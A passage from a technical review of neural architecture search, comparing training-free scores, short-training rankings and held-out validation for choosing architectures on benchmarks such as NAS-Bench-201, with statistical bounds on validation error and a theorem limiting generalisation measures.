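There is little evidence on language, and most of it concerns older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023) notes that a group of scores developed for image classifiers did much worse on language and speech benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' test on recurrent language models, two of their five scores were undefined, and the other three combined had a correlation of only 0.27 with performance. The best single score,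 jacov, reached 0.31, although earlier work had reported 0.56. They give no result for the parameter count. Ranking the models by their loss on held-out text after only eight epochs of training was far more informative than any of the scores, with a correlation of about 0.92.

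## From a good ranking to a good choice

A search returns one architecture, so a score can rank a whole search space well and still lead to a mediocre choice. In their 2026 re-run, Yang and colleagues measured both the ranking and the choice. They drew five samples of 3,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, took the highest-scoring architecture in each and averaged their test accuracies. The table compares these averages, in percent, with Spearman's rho over the whole space.

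| Score | Rho, CIFAR-10 | Selected accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.753 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| FLOPs | 0.753 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| ZiCo | 0.783 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| GradSign | 0.812 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| SWAP | 0.882 | 93.71 | 70.73 | 42.80 |
| T-CET | 0.824 | 93.99 | 72.12 | 43.77 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.913 | 93.60 | 69.99 | 44.90 |
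| MeCo | 0.915 | 93.12 | 69.42 | 42.22 |
| Equal-weight combination | 0.938 | 93.52 | 71.09 | 44.24 |
| NASWOT | 0.742 | 92.05 | 68.74 | 42.58 |
| Plain | 0.172 | 92.21 | 67.28 | 41.32 |
| Best possible choice | – | 94.33 | 73.37 | 47.25 |

On each of the three datasets, the first five scores have the same selected accuracy and standard deviation, so they almost certainly led to the same networks. Ranking by parameter count always selects the largest network in the sample, so the other four scores probably did too. SWAP's correlation is 0.13 higher than the parameter count's, but this made no difference to the choice of network.

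Measures with higher correlations sometimes led to worse choices. The networks chosen using MeCo were 0.87 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than those chosen using T-CET, another training-free score, although MeCo's correlation was much higher. The results varied a lot between samples (the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.53 points), so T-CET may not be reliably better. The equal-weight combination had the highest correlation, but its networks were slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the largest networks. Plain, a simple gradient score with almost no correlation, did about as well as NASWOT.

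The same thing happened in the much larger DARTS space. Yang and colleagues used each of several methods to choose one cell from the same pool of 100,000, then trained each chosen cell from five random starting points. The AZ-NAS cell had a test error of 3.11% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.09% for a cell picked at random, even though AZ-NAS had a correlation of 0.477 with predicted accuracy in this space.

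### Why a high correlation can hide a poor choice

Kendall's tau weights every pair of architectures equally, and only about 1% of pairs consist of two architectures from the top 10% of the search space. Suppose a score ranked the other 90% perfectly and placed them all below the top 10%, but put the top 10% in random order. Its expected tau would be 0.99 and its expected rho 0.999, but choosing the architecture with the best score would amount to drawing one at random from the top 10%. A score can therefore achieve a high correlation mostly by recognising weak architectures, which is usually easier than ranking the best ones.

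A search also tends to select candidates whose scores are too high. Suppose one network has a true accuracy of 94% and 100 others have 93%, and the score estimates each accuracy with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The largest of the 100 weaker networks' errors is typically about 1.25 points, so the highest score among them will be about 94.25%. The best network will miss the top score about two times in three, even though it would outscore any particular weaker network more than 90% of the time. Adding more weak candidates makes the best network even less likely to be selected.

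Real scores also have systematic errors. If a score overrates large networks, for example, a wider search will find even larger ones, and recomputing the score from new starting weights won't correct this.

Yang and colleagues found a clear case of a better ranking leading to a worse choice in the size space of NATS-Bench. On CIFAR-100, correcting their ranking with early validation results raised its correlation with test accuracy from 0.564 to 0.824. But the top architecture in the corrected ranking had an accuracy of only 67.60%, compared with 70.12% for the top one in the original ranking. Random search with early stopping typically reached between 68% and 69%. Yang and colleagues attribute the worse choice to a single misleading training curve, which hardly affected the overall correlation but changed which network ranked first.

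A similar mismatch appeared on NAS-Bench-201 when the same correction was applied to different initial rankings. Starting from AZ-NAS gave a final correlation of 0.929 and an average selected accuracy of 70.34% over the three datasets. Starting from the parameter count instead lowered the correlation to 0.862 but raised the accuracy to 71.39%.

### Ranking the best architectures

A more useful test for a search is how well a score ranks the good architectures. Dey, Shah and Bubeck (2021) reported this in *FEAR* for 1,000 random architectures from the NATS-Bench topology space.

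The FEAR method first trains each network until it reaches a modest training accuracy, such as 60% on CIFAR-10. This threshold is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses hand-designed image features. FEAR then freezes most of the layers, trains the last few for a little longer and ranks the networks by their training or validation accuracy. The idea is that a good architecture will already have learned useful features by the time its early layers are frozen.

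Dey and colleagues compared FEAR with ordinary training for a few epochs. For each group in the table, they chose the short training schedule whose results and running time were closest to FEAR's. The table shows each method's Spearman's rho with final test accuracy.

| Architectures compared | FEAR, CIFAR-10 | Short training, CIFAR-10 | FEAR, CIFAR-100 | Short training, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
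| Top 10% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Top 20% | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Top 30% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Top 50% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| All | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

FEAR's correlation on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.83 over all the architectures to 0.22 among the top 10%. The drop for short training is harder to interpret, because the runs in the last row lasted longer than the others. Some decline is unavoidable, because good architectures have such similar accuracies that chance differences between training runs can change their order. But this randomness can't explain all of the decline, since in the work of Dong and colleagues, the ranking of the top fifth from one run still agreed fairly well with the ranking from several runs.

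On CIFAR-10, short training ranked the whole sample better than FEAR did, but FEAR was better at finding the best networks. Of the 10% that FEAR ranked highest, 59% were truly in the top 10%, compared with 40% for short training. The difference in correlation within that group, 0.22 against 0.16, could easily be chance because the group includes only 100 networks.

Both methods can still save computation by removing weak candidates. Dey and colleagues found no architectures that were slow to reach the threshold but ended up among the most accurate. So they ran a random search of 500 architectures and dropped any candidate that took more than four times as long as the fastest one so far. On CIFAR-100, the search found networks with an average accuracy of 72.04%, compared with 72.08% for a search that trained every candidate for 50 epochs. It took about 40% of the time.

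### The noise in held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is also an imperfect score, but the size of its random error is easy to calculate. If a network has a true error rate p and a researcher tests it on n held-out images, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an error rate of 6% measured on 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.34 percentage points. Halving it would take 20,000 images. For comparison, the largest networks in Yang and colleagues' samples were on average 0.62 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best ones.

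Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the noise, because images that both classify correctly or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Only images on which exactly one network is wrong matter. If b and c are the shares of images that only the first or only the second network gets wrong, the standard error of the difference is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

Suppose two networks have error rates of 6% and 6.5%, and both misclassify the same 4.5% of images. The first network alone then misclassifies b = 1.5% of images, and the second alone misclassifies c = 2%. If both are tested on the same 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their error rates is 0.26 percentage points. With a separate set of 5,000 images for each network, it would be 0.48 points. The worse network would appear better about 3% of the time with shared images and about 15% of the time with separate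 ones.

These calculations leave out the randomness of training. In the DARTS experiment, the test error of the same cell varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.12 points. Training each finalist several times reduces the effect of this variation, but using more held-out images doesn't.

Withholding 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images should raise the error only slightly. Dong and Yang's ResNet has an error rate of about 9.2% with 25,000 training images and 6.0% with 50,000. If the error follows a power law, it would be about 6.4% with 45,000. Retraining the chosen architecture on all 50,000 images removes this 0.4-point increase, and the ranking of the candidates is unlikely to differ much between 45,000 and 50,000 images.

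Holding out data for validation has greater drawbacks when labelled data is scarce. With 500 labelled examples, holding out 100 leaves a fifth less for training, and at an error rate of 20% the standard error of the estimate would be 4 percentage points. Cross-validation would reduce the noise by holding out each part of the data in turn, but every candidate would need several training runs. A score computed from all 500 examples could be more useful here, if it worked, but most of the evidence for such scores comes from datasets with tens of thousands of examples.

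### Overfitting the validation set

Held-out accuracy also tends to be too high for the winner of a search. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) shows this by comparing local search, which improves an architecture through small changes, with two evolutionary algorithms on CIFAR-100. The evolutionary algorithms found architectures with higher validation accuracy. But between 100 and 18,000 evaluations, they lost their lead to local search when the comparison used test accuracy, because they had overfitted more to the validation set. After 100,000 evaluations, the three methods did not differ significantly, and all were clearly better than random search.

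There are limits on how bad this overfitting can get. Suppose a search can return any of K trained networks, and none of them used the validation images in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network's validation error is within

√(ln(2K/δ)/(2n))

of its true error. For 5,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 1.9 points for a single network, 3.7 points for all 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201 and 6.7 points for the roughly 10^18 architectures in the DARTS space. The limit grows slowly because K appears only inside a logarithm. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same point and adds that K must include every network the search could have returned, even if it never tried most of them.

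A worst-case guarantee of 3.7 points is too loose to show that one good architecture is half a point better than another, though the actual errors are usually much smaller. It is still far more informative than the bounds computed from training data, many of which exceed 100%.

Differentiable searches such as DARTS adjust continuous architecture parameters, so they have infinitely many candidates and K would be infinite. Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, extended the guarantee to this case. They assumed that a small change in the architecture parameters causes only a limited change in the trained network's outputs, and that the loss is well behaved. With n validation examples, they proved that with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ), all the candidates at once satisfy

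|test loss − validation loss| ≤ √(C(h + τ)/n)

where h is the effective number of architecture parameters multiplied by a logarithmic factor, and C is an unspecified constant. The candidate with the lowest validation loss therefore has a test loss at most twice this amount above the best available. The number of weights does not appear directly, so the guarantee can hold even if every candidate fits the training data perfectly. For a finite set of architectures, the required number of validation examples grows with the logarithm of the set's size, as before.

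Oymak and colleagues illustrated this with DARTS, which has 224 architecture parameters. Training error was zero after 30 epochs, so it could no longer be used to compare architectures. Validation error closely followed test error once there were about 250 validation images, which is surprisingly few. But they measured this on the supernet, so the result doesn't cover the final step of keeping only the strongest operations.

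The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the chosen network will be good. If all the candidates learned poorly from a small training set, we can only use the validation set to pick the least bad one.

### Rankings on new datasets

Someone who chooses a score because it worked on a benchmark assumes it will also work on a new dataset. This is reasonable for similar sets of photos. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on NAS-Bench-201, ranking architectures by validation error on CIFAR-10 predicted test error on CIFAR-100 as well as it predicted test error on CIFAR-10.

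Dey and colleagues tested a much less similar dataset. They generated 60,000 CIFAR-10-sized images of random noise and passed each one through ten small random networks. They labelled each image with the number of the network that gave the highest output. They trained the same 1,000 architectures on this artificial task and compared the results with several scores.

| Score | Spearman's rho on the artificial task |
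|---|---|
| FEAR | 0.55 |
| SynFlow | 0.00 |
| Jacobian covariance | −0.13 |
| GraSP | −0.25 |
| SNIP | −0.31 |
| Fisher | −0.42 |

SynFlow doesn't use the data, so it ranked the architectures as it would for CIFAR-10. Its correlation fell to zero because different architectures did well on the new task. No real dataset looks like this one, but the experiment shows that no fixed ranking of architectures can be right for every task. FEAR did better, probably because it trains each network on the task.

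Training-free scores can also stop working as soon as training begins. On CIFAR-10, Dey and colleagues found that the correlation for the Jacobian covariance score, a relative of NASWOT, fell from 0.69 on untrained networks to −0.02 after one epoch. The correlation for GraSP fell from 0.63 to −0.41. After one or two epochs, training error was a much better guide. These scores don't seem to track a property that a network keeps as it learns.

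*QuaNAS* (Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems on real data. It compared training-free scores with validation accuracy after short training in 35 pools of architectures. Each score was the best in at least one pool. In 19 pools, at least one score had a negative Kendall's tau, and in 15 pools even the best score had a tau below 0.3. A user with a new dataset would therefore struggle to know which score to trust.

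Results from earlier searches transferred better. For each earlier task in the same search space, QuaNAS estimates how much each design option, such as a certain depth or type of block, tends to raise or lower an architecture's rank. It averages these effects over the tasks and uses them to rank candidates for a new dataset. It gives training-free scores a smaller role and uses a check on the earlier tasks to set the weight of each source.

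Satria and colleagues tested this on 12 new datasets of images, time series, text and tables. For each dataset, they chose the top-ranked architecture before training any candidate on it. On nine of the 12, that architecture came within half a percentage point of a reference model or beat it. They then continued with a search of up to 100 short training runs. Averaged over the search, the gap to the best candidate was 2.7 to 3.9 times smaller than for five methods that started from scratch. Without the earlier searches, the gap more than doubled.

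This approach can choose an architecture without holding out data from the new dataset, but it relies on validation results from earlier datasets and on the new task resembling the earlier ones. Satria and colleagues found that the best way to reuse earlier results depended on the type of data. Averaging the effects worked best for tabular data, while separate models of each earlier task worked better for images, time series and text.

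### Rankings in new search spaces

Changing the search space can disrupt a generalisation measure as much as changing the dataset. For example, the generalisation bound of Shu and colleagues tracked test error on NAS-Bench-201 but correlated negatively with it on NAS-Bench-101.

A few fully trained architectures can help adapt existing scores to a new space. In *FENAS*, Mao, Feng and colleagues (2026) fitted a model that predicts accuracy from four scores: parameter count, SynFlow, NASWOT and Fisher. With 78 trained architectures from NAS-Bench-201, the predictions had a tau of 0.695 on CIFAR-10. In Yang and colleagues' re-run, none of the four scores alone had a tau above 0.58.

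However, training the architectures takes a lot of compute, and 78 of them would need about 55 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10. AZ-NAS reached a tau of 0.741 in the re-run without any trained architectures, although the two studies used different procedures. On NAS-Bench-101, where the wiring varies more, additional training results could not make up for information that the four scores lacked. The FENAS model improved from 0.616 with 100 trained architectures to only 0.683 with about 4,200, while a competing method that analyses the wiring directly reached 0.831 with the same number.

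### Correcting a ranking with short training runs

The second stage of Yang and colleagues' CoRA-NAS, which corrects the initial ranking with short training runs, helped most in the size space of NATS-Bench. It works as follows:

1. Choose about 6% of the candidates, spread evenly from the top to the bottom of the initial ranking. In the size space, this was 192 out of 3,000.
2. Train each one for about 15% of the usual number of epochs and record its validation accuracy after every epoch.
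3. Extend each curve to estimate the final accuracy, and rank the trained candidates by these estimates.
4. Subtract each candidate's position in the initial ranking from its position in the new one, with both expressed as fractions from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
5. Fit a model that predicts this difference from the architecture's layout, its parameter count and several training-free scores.
6. Add half of the predicted difference to the initial position of every candidate, including those that were never trained.
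7. Blend the result with the average for architectures that differ in one operation or width, giving that average a weight of 30%.

Suppose an architecture starts at 0.80 and the model predicts a difference of −0.30. Its corrected position is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. If similar architectures average 0.55, its final position is 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.62.

In the size space, the correction raised the average correlation from 0.747 to 0.894, above the parameter count's 0.824 and about the same as SynFlow's 0.891. The short runs showed which sizes did better, and the model extended this pattern to the rest.

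To check that the curves were responsible for the improvement, Yang and colleagues assigned them to the wrong architectures in the DARTS space. The correlation fell from 0.516 to 0.465, slightly below the initial ranking's 0.470. The result also depends on how much of the predicted difference the method adds. On CIFAR-100 in the size space, adding a quarter of it gave a correlation of 0.703, half gave 0.824 and all gave 0.917. They used half everywhere because the predictions may be less reliable in other spaces.

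A user who has held out images for the validation curves could also use those images to compare the finalists directly. In Ru and colleagues' experiments, training losses predicted final accuracy well, so they might work in place of the validation curves.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing finalists because the top of the corrected ranking can be wrong. They briefly trained each architecture on a shortlist of the highest scorers, then chose between them by their validation curves. For CIFAR-100 on NAS-Bench-201, training the whole shortlist took 2,400 epochs and raised the selected architecture's accuracy from 71.18% to 73.22%. The best network on the shortlist had 73.51%, and a random search with the same amount of training reached 71.01%. The scores produced a good shortlist, but choosing well from it required validation data.

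Short training runs don't always help. The vision transformers in ViT-Bench-101 are so close in accuracy that their early curves did not show which were better, and extending the curves mostly amplified noise.

### A limit on estimates from training data

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, without further assumptions, any such score is limited in what it can do. A better score might therefore not avoid all these failures.

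They call a generalisation bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. Their main theorem concerns estimates that depend only on the trained network and its training set. Let d be the VC dimension of the class of networks, and let the training set have n examples, with n at most d/2. Large networks trained on ordinary datasets usually meet this condition. Then for any such estimate, there are learning algorithms and data distributions for which it is wrong by at least about

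(d − n)/(4d)

roughly half the time. This is 12.5 percentage points when n = d/2, and it approaches 25 points as d grows. The result holds even if some network in the class classifies everything correctly.

The argument starts with d images that the networks can label in any way. Give each image one of two labels at random, and suppose the training set contains half of the images. Now compare two learners:

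- The first happens to favour the true labelling, and outputs it whenever it fits the training set. Its error is 0.
- The second picks at random from all the labellings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its error over all the images is about 25%.

Someone who sees only the training set and the learned labelling can't tell which learner produced that labelling. The true labels of the unseen images are random, so the true labelling is equally likely to be any labelling that fits the training set. The second learner's output has exactly the same distribution. Any estimate of the error must therefore have the same range of values for both learners, although the first has an error of 0 and the second about 25%. Always estimating 12.5% would be wrong by 12.5 points each time, and no other rule can be reliably closer for both.

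A validation set does not have this limit because its labels provide new information. The first learner would classify every validation image correctly, and the second would misclassify about half of the unseen ones.

Architecture search only needs to rank candidates, not estimate their exact error, but the same argument applies. If one candidate has learned the true labelling and another has learned a random one that fits the training set, a score computed from the two labellings and the training set will rank the first candidate higher only half the time.

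Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem covers most of the classic measures, including those based on VC dimension, weight norms, margins, sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They acknowledge that others may disagree about which bounds it covers, or about whether a bound needs to be tight in every case. The theorem does not imply that a given score fails on a given dataset.

It also leaves out how each network was trained, which is known during a search and can help. For instance, if an algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same network, its training error is a good estimate of its test error. Gastpar and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for estimates that may use a full description of the learning algorithm. It shows that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of task well, it fails on some other tasks with similar-looking training sets, and no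 estimate can reliably distinguish the two.

Their example uses inputs that are lists of d whole numbers from 0 to 10. The label is the remainder when a weighted sum of these numbers is divided by 11, and the learner has to find the weights. Any two different rules agree on exactly one input in 11, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong about 91% of the time. With fewer than d examples, many rules fit the training set. An algorithm biased towards a certain family of rules will succeed when the true rule belongs to that family, but it may fit the training set just as well when the true rule does not. Across a mixture of such tasks, any estimate of the error is off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip between 0% and 91%.

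This task is very different from ordinary image classification, although some neural networks can learn similar rules. It is meant to show that knowing the algorithm isn't enough if the data could follow any pattern.

Under both theorems, a score can work if it comes with a suitable assumption about the data or the algorithm. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating these assumptions openly. A sharpness score, for example, might assume that training on a certain kind of data finds a flat minimum near the starting weights. The mixup scores assume that the average of two images from the same class still belongs to that class, and QuaNAS assumes that a new task resembles earlier ones. The function-based bound that Zhang and Louis tested assumes that training picks functions roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce them.

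Assumptions like these are plausible for many photos but would fail if the labels were random. For an unfamiliar dataset, the training examples alone may not show whether an assumption holds. A few hundred held-out examples could at least reveal a large failure, such as the chosen network doing much worse than a simple baseline.
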